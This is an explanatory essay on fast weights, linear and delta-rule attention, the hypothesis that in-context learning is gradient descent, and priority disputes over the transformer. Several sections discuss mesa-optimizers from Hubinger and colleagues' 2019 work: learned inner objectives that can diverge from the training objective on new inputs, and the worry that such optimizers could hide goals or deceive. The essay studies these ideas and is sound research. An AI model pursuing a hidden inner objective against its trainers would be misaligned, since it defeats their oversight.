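The designs that companies have adopted combine the delta rule with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025 with 80 billion weights, uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of standard attention. According to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*, it runs more than ten times as fast on contexts over 32,000 tokens and performs about as well as conventional models with 32 billion weights. But Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, found that it performed worse than the older Qwen3 32B. Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, so this result does not show whether the architecture caused the difference.

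Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced a much larger model with the same kind of mixture. Qwen's specifications list 397 billion weights and 60 layers, of which 45 use Gated DeltaNet. Each of these 45 layers has 64 value heads of dimension 128. If every head keeps its own 128 × 128 matrix, the model has about 47 million fast weights, compared with three in Schmidhuber's parked-car network of 1991. This number doesn't change with the length of the input.

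Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, went further in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that relies on Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. The model card lists 93 layers, 69 of which use this form of attention, and a context of a million tokens. K3's November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 of those layers and changed only the other 24, Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

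These models establish somewhat less than Marie assumes in taking Qwen3.5 as clear evidence that Gated DeltaNet scales. They all keep about a quarter of their layers for another kind of attention, which can retrieve details that a fixed-size memory has lost, and nobody has published a version with the same size and training but without the delta layers. Small experiments may also overstate the delta rule's advantage. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared it with softmax attention in layers of increasing width. The delta rule's advantage in perplexity fell from 2.79 at a width of 128 to 2.55, then 1.12, and at a width of 1,024 softmax attention was ahead by 0.10. A stronger argument for using the delta rule in large models is that it needs fewer computing resources on long inputs.

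All these models use the simpler designs, with one matrix per head and one correction per item. None uses a mesa-layer or has a small network as its memory.

### An inner objective written by people

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce an inner optimizer with an objective that nobody had written. Researchers later built an inner optimizer into test-time training layers and MesaNet deliberately, and wrote its loss themselves. An engineer can calculate this loss at every step and check whether the update reduced it, which is impossible for an objective hidden in the activations.

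But people specify only the form of the loss. In the example, the mesa-layer's design ensures that the key (1, 0) returns 3, while training determines what (1, 0) stands for and why 3 is worth storing. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore say that training discovers MesaNet's inner objectives but not its optimizer. In a trained MesaNet, they found that the inner problems differed widely. In almost every layer, the problems of one or two heads became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while those of the other heads stayed easy.

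Some designers leave more to training. In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) connect a small network to a second one that receives feedback on each answer and controls how strongly the fast weights change. Training therefore also determines when the network learns, and the update has no explicit target like the delta rule's v.

A written loss can also be the wrong one. The delta rule rewards a memory for returning its values accurately, even if those values don't help predict the text. Two methods from 2026 try to bring the inner and outer objectives closer together. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* changes the inner target, so that the fast weights learn to predict the network's hidden state at the next position instead of a stand-in computed from nearby activations. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* keeps the inner loss and changes the outer one.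 It adds questions about earlier material during a late stage of training, so that the slow weights learn to store what the network will need later.

Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that building a search procedure into a system by hand might make training less likely to create another. These layers would be well suited to testing that suggestion, but their designers have measured perplexity, recall and speed instead. MesaNet also alternates its mesa-layers with ordinary feed-forward layers, and the written loss does not limit what training can build from the two together.

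## In-context learning and the gradient descent hypothesis, 2020 to 2026

A large language model can get better at a task from examples in its input, even though the ordinary transformer, unlike test-time training layers, was not designed with an inner loss. Starting in 2022, several groups argued that transformers do this by performing gradient descent in their activations while their weights stay fixed.

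### GPT-3 and the inner loop

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word or part of a word in a large collection of text. At the time, people usually adapted a language model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues put examples in the prompt instead. To translate a phrase from English to French, they could supply an instruction, several English phrases with their French translations, and then the phrase to be translated. GPT-3 then continued the text.

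Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contained only an instruction, a *one-shot* prompt added one example, and a *few-shot* prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% correctly. The few-shot score was as good as the best from fine-tuned models that also answered without consulting documents. They trained eight models of different sizes, and the benefit of examples often grew with size.

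GPT-3's results were uneven. With examples in the prompt, it removed random symbols from a word 66.9% of the time but restored a word spelled backwards only 0.4% of the time. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, while guessing would score about 33%.

Brown and colleagues described all this in the vocabulary of meta-learning. Training on text was the outer loop, and they introduced the term "in-context learning" for the inner loop. They wrote that their method was closest in structure to RL², the meta-reinforcement learning system of 2016, and that it also resembled the LSTM experiments of 2001. Another version of the text, *GPT 3*, contrasts slow learning by gradient descent with fast learning "implemented within the context activations of the model". Unlike in the earlier work, nobody had assembled a set of tasks for the outer loop.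 Brown and colleagues suggested that ordinary text already contains many, because a single passage sometimes repeats the same small task several times.

Brown and colleagues left open whether, in the inner loop, a model learns a new task from the examples or only uses them to identify which of the tasks it already knows is wanted. They stated in a footnote that their terms covered both possibilities. High scores on translation or general knowledge don't show which is happening, because GPT-3's training data included plenty of both.

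### Transformers trained on regression

Recognition is a less likely explanation when there are infinitely many possible tasks. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs, with a new random linear function for each sequence. Given examples of a function not seen in training, the transformers predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem. The design was similar to that of the 2001 experiments, with a transformer in place of the LSTM.

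Akyürek and colleagues proved in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022) that a chain of transformer layers can carry out one step of gradient descent. In their experiments, small trained transformers behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares. But the proof used hand-chosen weights, and it was unclear whether training would produce them.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

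*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gave a much simpler construction that needs only one layer of attention without the softmax. A problem with two examples illustrates it. Inputs of 1 and 2 have outputs of 2 and 4, and the task is to predict the output for an input of 3.

Ordinary gradient descent would fit a model that predicts wx, where w is a single weight. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

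L(w) = ½(w·1 − 2)² + ½(w·2 − 4)²

If w starts at 0, the gradient is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w to 1.0, and the model then predicts 3.0 for an input of 3.

The attention layer receives three items, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Each combines an input with its output, and the 0 marks the place for the missing answer. The layer then does the following:

1. Its key and query matrices pick out the inputs, so the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3.
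2. Its value matrix calculates the error that the starting weight makes on each example. These errors are 0 − 2 = −2 and 0 − 4 = −4.
3. It multiplies each key by the query, which gives scores of 3 and 6, then multiplies each value by its score and adds the results: −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30.
4. Its output matrix multiplies the sum by the learning rate, 0.1, and adds the result, −3.0, to the empty place. A final change of sign turns it into the prediction.

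Leaving out the two changes of sign, the whole calculation is

0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 3.0

which is the answer that gradient descent gave. The reason is the regrouping that makes linear attention equivalent to a fast weight memory. The part that does not involve the query, 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2), equals 1.0, the new value of w. The layer never stores this number as a connection strength. It exists only implicitly, in the way the layer's output depends on the query.

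The correct answer is 6, because each output is twice its input, and the first step gets only halfway there, to 3. Each additional layer can take another step, so a transformer of this kind can take only as many steps as it has layers. The first layer also updates the examples by subtracting from each output the part the new weight already accounts for. The outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and an identical second layer adds 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. The implicit weight goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, as the circulating signal did in the earlier example of Cotter and Conwell's fixed-weight network.

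### What training finds

The construction shows what a layer could do but not what training produces, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables. They compared the trained layer with the construction, whose learning rate they had chosen to minimize its average loss.

The trained and constructed layers made nearly identical predictions on 10,000 new problems, and their predictions responded almost identically to small changes in the input. Different algorithms could still behave this similarly, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for a difference of scale that has no effect on the output, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer built by averaging the two sets of weights had the same loss as either original.

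The trained layer also failed where gradient descent did, and the errors of both grew rapidly when inputs were larger than in training. In the running example, a learning rate of 0.1 suits inputs of 1 and 2. If the examples are instead (3, 6) and (6, 12), the correct w is still 2, but one step takes w from 0 to 0.1 × (6·3 + 12·6) = 9. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 27, which is further from 6 than the initial guess of 0. The inner loop cannot reduce the learning rate because it is part of the slow weights.

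Models with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed most of the difference to a second operation, which transforms the inputs at each layer so that the loss surface is more evenly curved and each gradient step makes more progress. They called the combination of gradient steps and this operation GD++. For a five-layer model, they had to fit a learning rate and a correction strength for each layer, ten numbers in all, and GD++ then matched the model's predictions almost perfectly. However, averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for deeper models came mainly from their behaviour.

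The match was also looser with the softmax and the other components of a standard transformer. Unlike in language models, each item combined an input with its output. When the researchers presented inputs and outputs separately, a two-layer model took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer learned to copy each output to the position of the matching input, and its second layer took one gradient step. They could train this model only with a softmax in the first layer. They expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

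### From regression to next-token prediction

In these experiments the outer loop directly rewarded learning from examples, whereas language models are trained only to predict what comes next. Later in 2023, von Oswald and colleagues used a task closer to language modeling in the paper that also introduced the mesa-layer. They trained transformers to predict the next vector in sequences where each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so a network had to work out the matrix from the sequence to predict well.

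Their hypothesis was that the network fits a temporary matrix Φ by reducing its error on the transitions so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is the vector at position i. The researchers compare Φ to a set of fast weights held in the network's short-term memory. A single layer of linear attention, trained only to predict the next vector, carried out one gradient step on this loss almost exactly. Models with six layers were harder to interpret, but their weights were highly regular. For each attention head, 16 numbers could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy.

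For standard transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, the evidence came from *probes*. A probe is a simple linear function that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. Three findings fitted the hypothesis:

- After training, a probe could recover the previous vector from the output of the first layer. The network therefore brings each input together with its output, as the gradient step requires.
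- The next vector became easier to read from layer to layer, and with longer sequences.
- The same was true of the inputs after correction for curvature, an intermediate result that the proposed algorithm needs.

The second finding is weak support by itself, because any network that predicts well must make the answer available by its last layer. The third is more specific, since a network using another method would be less likely to calculate this quantity. But a probe can't show that the network uses the information it finds. Further support comes from a separate comparison, in which the errors of three- and seven-layer transformers fell with sequence length almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers had set the algorithm's parameters to maximize its performance, not to match the transformers.

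They then gave the same transformers regression examples, which were not in the training data. The error fell as the number of examples increased. A network trained only to continue sequences had therefore learned a procedure that also worked on a different kind of problem, similar to what Brown and colleagues had observed on a larger scale in GPT-3.

### When training reaches gradient descent

These experimental findings left open why training should arrive at gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) answered the question for one layer of linear attention. In their sequences, too, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix. The matrix can change the sign or phase of each coordinate but not its size.

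They proved that training converges to one step of gradient descent under two main conditions. The layer's weights must start in a simple diagonal pattern, and the first vector of each sequence must come from a suitably symmetric distribution. Drawing the vector's coordinates independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero satisfies the second condition.

The same paper proves that the resulting algorithm can be bad at its task. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for a coordinate of size x is approximately the correct value multiplied by

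c·x²

where c is a constant that training fixes. The prediction is right only if c equals 1/x², but c has to serve coordinates of every size. If the sizes follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the value that minimizes the average squared error is

c = (average of x⁴) / (average of x⁶) = 3/15 = 1/5

A coordinate of size 1 then gets a prediction of one-fifth of its true value, a coordinate of size 2 gets four-fifths, and a coordinate of size 3 gets nine-fifths. Across all sequences, the ratio of prediction to true value averages one-fifth, and longer sequences do not improve it. The outer loop has found the best step size for one gradient step, but one step is not enough for this problem. If every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one value of c works for all of them and the predictions become exact.

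Zheng and colleagues also proved that if every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, training does not lead to plain gradient descent unless researchers force the important matrices to stay diagonal. In simulations, the layer instead learned something like gradient descent with a correction for curvature. The learned algorithm therefore depends on the data even in the simplest possible model, and nobody has a comparable proof for a full language model trained on text.

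### Objections from real language models

Alongside the work on regression, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai et al., 2023) argued for a stronger claim, that examples in a prompt change a language model in much the same way as fine-tuning on them would. This would be gradient descent on the whole language model rather than on a small regression model inside it.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the hypothesis on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They either put up to eight labelled examples in the model's prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. In-context learning was generally more accurate. The fine-tuned model classified 42% of the news articles correctly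 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The model's ten most probable output words also differed more between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between prompts with the same examples in a different order.

In-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their gradients, so the order cannot matter. In the running example, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) still gives 3.0. When LLaMa-7B learned in context, its outputs varied with the order, and they varied more than after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time.

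Shen and colleagues also objected to the constructed weights. If LLaMa-7B used the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, over 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would have to be zero, but far fewer are close to zero. The constructed output matrix also depends on the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt. In the language model GPT-J, the ability to learn in context stayed roughly constant during a period of training when the weights kept changing, so it cannot depend on one exact set of weights.

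These findings are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against regression inside the activations. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned single matrices as a substitute for the small inner model, but they acknowledge that they could not search for the right part of the network. Moreover, the construction never puts the updated weight in a stored matrix. The argument from zeros is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and a network that represents its inputs in different coordinates could perform the same calculation with dense matrices. The sensitivity to order is harder to answer, because it means that a language model must at least be doing something in addition to summing over its examples.

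Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, examined the evidence for the stronger claim. Dai and colleagues had measured whether fine-tuning and examples in the prompt change a model's activations in the same direction. Deutch and colleagues found that one of these measures was flawed because it could give two random changes a similarity of 0.25. They corrected the measures and added a comparison with an untrained transformer, which cannot learn in context. The table gives the average similarities over five classification tasks, with 1 meaning identical directions.

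| Change compared | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the attention layers | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Attention scores | 0.22 | 0.15 |

On the first measure, the untrained model scored as well as the trained one. On the second, the trained model scored higher on average, but on only three of the five tasks. All the similarities are low, so they would be poor evidence of equivalence even without the comparison to the untrained model.

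Deutch and colleagues point to a structural reason. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on an error calculated at the end of the network and passed backwards. A transformer reading a prompt has no backward pass, so each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. When they fine-tuned each layer using the error in that layer's own prediction, most of the similarities rose, but they remained low. They note that this problem seldom arises in the regression work, where the inner model is shallow.

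### Other accounts

The best-known alternative is the *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It is a circuit of attention heads in two layers. One head adds to each word a record of the word before it. A later head uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current word, and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the current word is "Ada", the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely. A looser form of the circuit finds similar items instead of identical ones and averages what came next.

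This account agrees with that of von Oswald and colleagues about the first layer, since they also found that trained transformers begin by joining neighbouring items. The two accounts differ about the later layers. An average of stored outputs always lies within their range, so in the running example it cannot exceed 4, however many layers the network has, whereas a fitted line can reach 6. Von Oswald and colleagues tested the difference by replacing softmax attention layers with linear ones. When the vectors had enough dimensions, the replacement made little difference after the first layer, even though retrieving the best match depends on the softmax. They also showed that prediction by similarity gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, while least squares is barely affected. Regression therefore describes the later layers better on these tasks. In text, however, copying is often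 correct because names and phrases repeat.

A third account, from Xie and colleagues (2021), treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They argue that a model learns many possible tasks or topics from its training text, then uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one is most likely. The coin-flipping LSTM infers the bias of the coin in the same way. The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts can both be true. If the unknown weight w has a bell-curve prior centred on 0, and the outputs contain random noise, the Bayesian estimate is the solution of a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent is one way to calculate that solution.

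The fourth account, which concerns language models directly, dates from 2023, when Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues found that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. Todd and colleagues called it a *function vector*. They extracted it from a small number of attention heads while a model read examples such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. When they added the vector to the model's activations on a new prompt with no examples, the model tended to produce opposites. This looks more like recognizing a task than fitting a new function, although a vector could also carry the result of fitting.

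The accounts give different answers in the running example. The Bayesian line assumes a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise.

| Procedure | Calculation | Prediction for an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.0 × 3 | 3.0 |
| Averaging by similarity, with a softmax | 5% of 2 and 95% of 4 | 3.9 |
| Bayesian inference | 10/(5 + 1) × 3 | 5.0 |
| Least squares, or many gradient steps | 2 × 3 | 6.0 |
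| Recognizing the task as doubling | 2 × 3 | 6.0 |

As the last two lines show, accuracy alone cannot establish what GPT-3 was doing, because a model that fits a linear function to the examples gives the same answer as one that recognizes doubling.

Results from 2025 suggest that several of these mechanisms coexist. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 language models. Performance on few-shot tasks depended more on the heads that produce function vectors than on induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences from many random sources.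 They could describe the models' behaviour as a mixture of four algorithms. Some retrieved a source known from training, while others worked out a new one. The dominant algorithm changed with the variety of the data and the length of training.

The coin-flip experiments of 2026 fit this picture, since small trained transformers closely matched the Bayesian ideal but language models often did not. Dherin and colleagues' equivalence between a prompt and a small weight change holds whatever the prompt contains, so it does not by itself show that the change reduces any particular loss, as the gradient account requires.

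It is well established that gradient descent explains in-context learning in small transformers trained on regression-like data, but there is almost no direct evidence that it explains in-context learning in language models generally. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, was right to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it learned in training, since the answer seems to vary with the model, the task and the stage of training.

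### Does "mesa-optimizer" fit?

Both papers by von Oswald and colleagues use Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimization", and the later one presents its transformers as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs". The term fits well in one respect, because the designers wrote only the outer loss and training produced a procedure that reduces another loss inside the network. Learned gradient descent also meets the 2019 definition better than a bandit player's behaviour did, because Hubinger and colleagues named gradient descent as an example of an optimizer.

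The models fit the details of that definition less closely, since it requires a search through possibilities and an explicitly represented objective. A single attention layer computes one fixed sum without comparing alternatives, and it calculates the errors on the examples but not the loss. Deeper models look more like a search because each layer improves on the previous layer's solution, but a seven-layer model can take only about seven steps.

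The largest difference is in what the procedure optimizes. The red-seeking agent in the 2019 paper has an objective about the world, and it can do better by acting. The transformer's inner loss measures how well a temporary model fits items already in the context. The network cannot change those items, so it can reduce the loss only by fitting them better. The inner loss is also nearly the same as the outer one, because both measure errors in predicting the next item. Finding an optimizer of this kind gives little reason to expect deception or a hidden goal, and it does not make the more worrying kind of optimizer much more likely.

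Even so, the inner loss can be wrong for data unlike the training data. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence models regression examples, the error briefly rose before it fell. They traced this to the way the network pairs items. In training, each vector determined the next, so the network learned to treat every neighbouring pair as an input and its output. In a list of regression examples, the output of one example and the input of the next are also neighbours, but they are unrelated.

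In the running example, the list is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. The network should learn from 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, but its inner loss also includes 2 → 2 and 4 → 3. The weight that best fits all four pairs is 26/25 = 1.04, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3.12 instead of 6. Optimizing this loss better would not help, because 1.04 already minimizes it. The researchers reduced the error considerably by training a separator to put between the examples. The inner objective had matched the outer one throughout training but differed from it on a new kind of input. Hubinger and colleagues had described this pattern, though here it led only to a bad prediction.

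## Why earlier work was renamed and rediscovered

In 1990, Cotter and Conwell used the name fixed-weight learning for what researchers now call in-context learning. Schmidhuber's fast weight programmer has had even more names. It was first called the "fast weight controller", according to Irie and Gershman, and in 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that its memory update was what others had just begun to call linear attention. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced another name, *hypernetwork*, for a network that generates the weights of another network.

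| Earlier name | Later name | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weight controller (1991) | Linear attention (2020) | Rediscovery, probably independent | Katharopoulos and colleagues started from the transformer's attention; Schlag and colleagues pointed out the match a year later |
| Fixed-weight learning (1990) | In-context learning (2020) | New result on an old idea | Brown and colleagues acknowledged the LSTM experiments of 2001; they added that training on ordinary text can be enough |
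| Fast weight controller (1991) | Hypernetwork (2016) | New name for the general idea, with new designs | Ha and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's papers of 1992 and 1993 |
| Optimization daemon (about 2016) | Mesa-optimizer (2019) | Deliberate renaming, with new analysis | Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they hoped to "supplant" the older framework |
| Quasi-RNN (2017), Simple Recurrent Unit (2018) | Mamba (2024) | Mostly renaming, with a faster implementation | Irie and Gershman compare the equations |

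The last row illustrates a complaint of Irie and Gershman, that the field has no naming conventions and so its names hide simple mathematical relations. An LSTM updates its memory cells by the rule

new cell = r × old cell + i × new content

where the gates r and i control how much to keep and how much to add. The LSTM calculates its gates from the latest input and its own previous output. Mamba and its two predecessors use the same rule but calculate the gates from recent inputs alone. This makes them less expressive, but it lets a computer process all the positions in a text in parallel.

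The names Mamba2 and Gated Linear Attention are just as uninformative. Both designs are outer product memories that fade, and their update rules differ mainly in how the fading is applied. At a given step, Mamba2 might keep 90% of every row of its matrix, while Gated Linear Attention might keep 90% of one row and 50% of another.

### Hypernetworks

Irie and Gershman also write that later researchers "rebranded" the core idea of fast weight programmers as hypernetworks. That is fair for the general idea of training one network to produce another's weights, but it omits the differences in design. Ha and colleagues took their inspiration for hypernetworks from evolutionary computing, especially HyperNEAT, a 2009 method that evolves a small network to set the weights of a large one, but they used gradient descent, as Schmidhuber had in 1991.

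Their *static* hypernetwork turns a short list of numbers for each layer of an image classifier into that layer's weights. In a test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 trained weights expanded four numbers into 12,544 weights. The classifier was right 99.24% of the time, compared with 99.28% after ordinary training. The generated weights stay the same for every image, so they are not fast weights, and the method provides a compact description of a network rather than a memory.

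The *dynamic* hypernetwork is closer to the 1991 system, because a small recurrent network changes the weights of a larger one at every step. It has the same size problem that Schmidhuber had solved with the outer product. A main network with 1,000 units has a million recurrent connections, and generating them all from a list of 16 numbers would take 16 million trained weights. Ha and colleagues instead let the hypernetwork multiply each row of a fixed matrix by a single number, which takes only 16,000 trained weights on top of the matrix.

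This solution limits how the weights can change, because it only multiplies each row of a fixed matrix by a number. For example, multipliers of 0.5 and 2 turn the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) into (1, 0) and (2, 6). No multiplier can change the zero, but adding an outer product can put any number in its place. The hypernetwork also recomputes its multipliers at each step from its own hidden state, so nothing accumulates in the weights it generates. A fact from early in a text survives only if a hidden state retains it, whereas a fast weight programmer stores its memory in the changing weights.

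### What the papers cite

Ha and colleagues credited Schmidhuber, but later authors do not always do so. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea to the 1992 article on fast weights, and credits Ha and colleagues with the term and with scaling the method up. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) cites only Ha and colleagues when it introduces hypernetworks. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) introduce them by citing Ha and colleagues and a 2024 paper, but not Schmidhuber, although their system is similar in concept to the one from 1991. It reads three solved examples of a puzzle and writes all the weights of a tiny transformer, which can then solve new cases of the same puzzle on its own. Their discussion of related work cites a 2017 paper for fast weights.

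The next table compares how far back several papers go when they discuss related work on learning to learn or on networks that produce weights.

| Paper | Earliest such work credited |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Cotter and Conwell, 1990 |
| Ha and colleagues, 2016 | Schmidhuber, 1992 |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Three papers from 2016 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2020 | Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001 |
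| Von Oswald and colleagues, first version 2022 | Schmidhuber, 1987 |
| Fehr and Torr, 2026 | Papers from 2016 |

A 2022 paper cites older work than any of the earlier papers do, so the field did not forget its past steadily. An author's knowledge of the literature may matter more than the date of the paper. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list seven works on meta-learning, six from 2016 and 2017 and one from 2001. In their contributions statement, they credit a co-author, Pranav Shyam, with helping to connect the project to the meta-learning literature. Establishing how common omissions are would require counting citations across the whole field, not just in a handful of papers.

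### Who invented the transformer?

Schmidhuber's complaints about credit are older than the transformer. Analytics India Magazine recounts a 2015 article in which he accused Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of citing each other heavily while failing to credit the field's pioneers. LeCun has denied such charges, and Wikipedia's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes him as saying that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". That exchange was about deep learning in general.

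A narrower dispute concerned the word "attention". Dzmitry Bahdanau, lead author of a 2014 translation system that made attention popular, wrote an account of how the term arose, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy published. Schmidhuber objected that the term had first appeared in his 1992 article on fast weights. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* points out that the word isn't in that article. It does appear in his 1993 paper on recurrent fast weights, so he was right to claim an early use, though he named the wrong paper.

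*Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), a timeline by Schmidhuber with a preface by David Ha, the first author of *HyperNetworks*, makes the larger claim. It dates "the first kind of Transformer" to a technical report of 26 March 1991, and identifies this as what people now call the unnormalized linear transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning and had no part in the 1991 research, gives the comparison some support in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, which recommends the fast weight article as an example of early approaches "fundamentally similar to modern transformers".

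In a June 2026 review of the timeline, Andreas Maier (akmaier) accepted that the transformer's mathematical ancestry is deeper than the usual citations suggest, but rejected the statement that transformers "were simply invented in 1991". The 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues combined scaled attention scores, several attention heads per layer, information about word order, normalization, a training recipe and calculations that suit modern hardware. Together these made attention work on real collections of text.

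The evidence favours Maier's reading. Schmidhuber's system of 1991 already had the core of linear attention, whose descendants now matter commercially in models such as Kimi K3. But several parts of the transformer were missing:

- **The softmax.** The 1991 system had no equivalent of this step, which lets a transformer pick one memory out of a large store.
- **Parallel training.** The squashing function that followed each write made every update depend on the one before, so a computer could not process all positions at once.
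- **Scale.** The experiments of 1991 used three fast weights. The original transformer had 213 million weights, by the count of Brown and colleagues.

When Schlag and colleagues compared models of equal size in 2021, the outer product rule still predicted text worse than softmax attention, so more computing power alone would not have made the two perform equally well.

Publishing an idea first is also different from influencing later work. The transformer's designers could build on Bahdanau's translation system and on other attention research from 2016 and 2017, and Schlag and colleagues established the formal link to fast weights only four years after the transformer appeared. Bahdanau told Karpathy that he had lacked the "foresight" to see that attention could be a network's core operation. Vaswani and colleagues made it the core operation of the transformer. Vaswani has declined personal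 credit, saying "This isn't about me", but the remark doesn't address Schmidhuber's claim.

Maier endorses Schmidhuber's rule that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and the person who popularizes it should get credit only for popularizing it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply here. Vaswani and colleagues popularized a component, but they also invented a combination. And if an algebraic match is enough for priority, some of the credit for Schmidhuber's 1991 work belongs to Aizerman and colleagues, who used the same algebra in 1964, and to Steinbuch and Kohonen for their outer product memories.

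### Four explanations

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, because researchers who share the same problems and tools tend to reach the same results. The two meta-reinforcement learning papers of November 2016, which had nearly identical designs, fit this well. Linear attention fits less well, because researchers reached the same mathematics while working on different problems. In 1991 Schmidhuber wanted more changing variables for each trained weight. Katharopoulos and colleagues wanted to make transformers faster on long sequences, a problem that did not exist in 1991.

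In a 1965 book, Merton also described the habit of crediting an idea to the recent author from whom one learned it. He called this the "palimpsestic syndrome", after manuscripts in which a later text covers an earlier one. The term fits the history of hypernetworks. Ha and colleagues cited the earlier work, but their own paper became the standard citation for the idea.

Ha and colleagues suggested lack of computing power as a possible reason Schmidhuber's 1993 recurrent version of fast weights remained mainly a thought experiment. This is a good explanation of why researchers neglected fast weights in the 1990s, when Schmidhuber's training algorithm was impractical for large networks, but it cannot explain why later researchers with plenty of computing power did not cite the earlier work.

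Different names contribute more to such omissions, because a search for "linear attention" will not find a paper about "fast weight controllers". Irie and Gershman give an example from neuroscience, where Limbacher and Legenstein's 2020 model was very similar to the outer product version of 1991. Even people who know both subjects can miss a connection. Hinton had worked on fast weights in 1987 and co-authored the 2016 paper that linked them to attention, yet in 2022 he asked whether fast weights could "mimic a simplified transformer". Irie and Gershman reply that Schlag and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that they could. Irie has an interest in this claim as a co-author of the 2021 paper, but the equations are easy to check.

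The best explanation for the omissions of Hubinger and colleagues is that they and the researchers behind the older work belonged to separate communities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the work of Hubinger and colleagues, and most of the people they thank for comments were known for research on AI safety or related questions about the future. But the separation was never complete. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, had slides by Schmidhuber (2017) on its website that listed his 1993 networks "that can learn to run their own weight change algorithm". Hubinger and colleagues could also have found the older work through the papers they cited.

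### What this cost safety research

The clearest harm came in 2020, when some people who worried about AI risk mistook learning with frozen weights for a new discovery. Cotter and Conwell's theorem was then 30 years old, and the LSTM experiments were 19 years old. Anyone who knew this work could have started with the open question of what the inner procedure's objective is.

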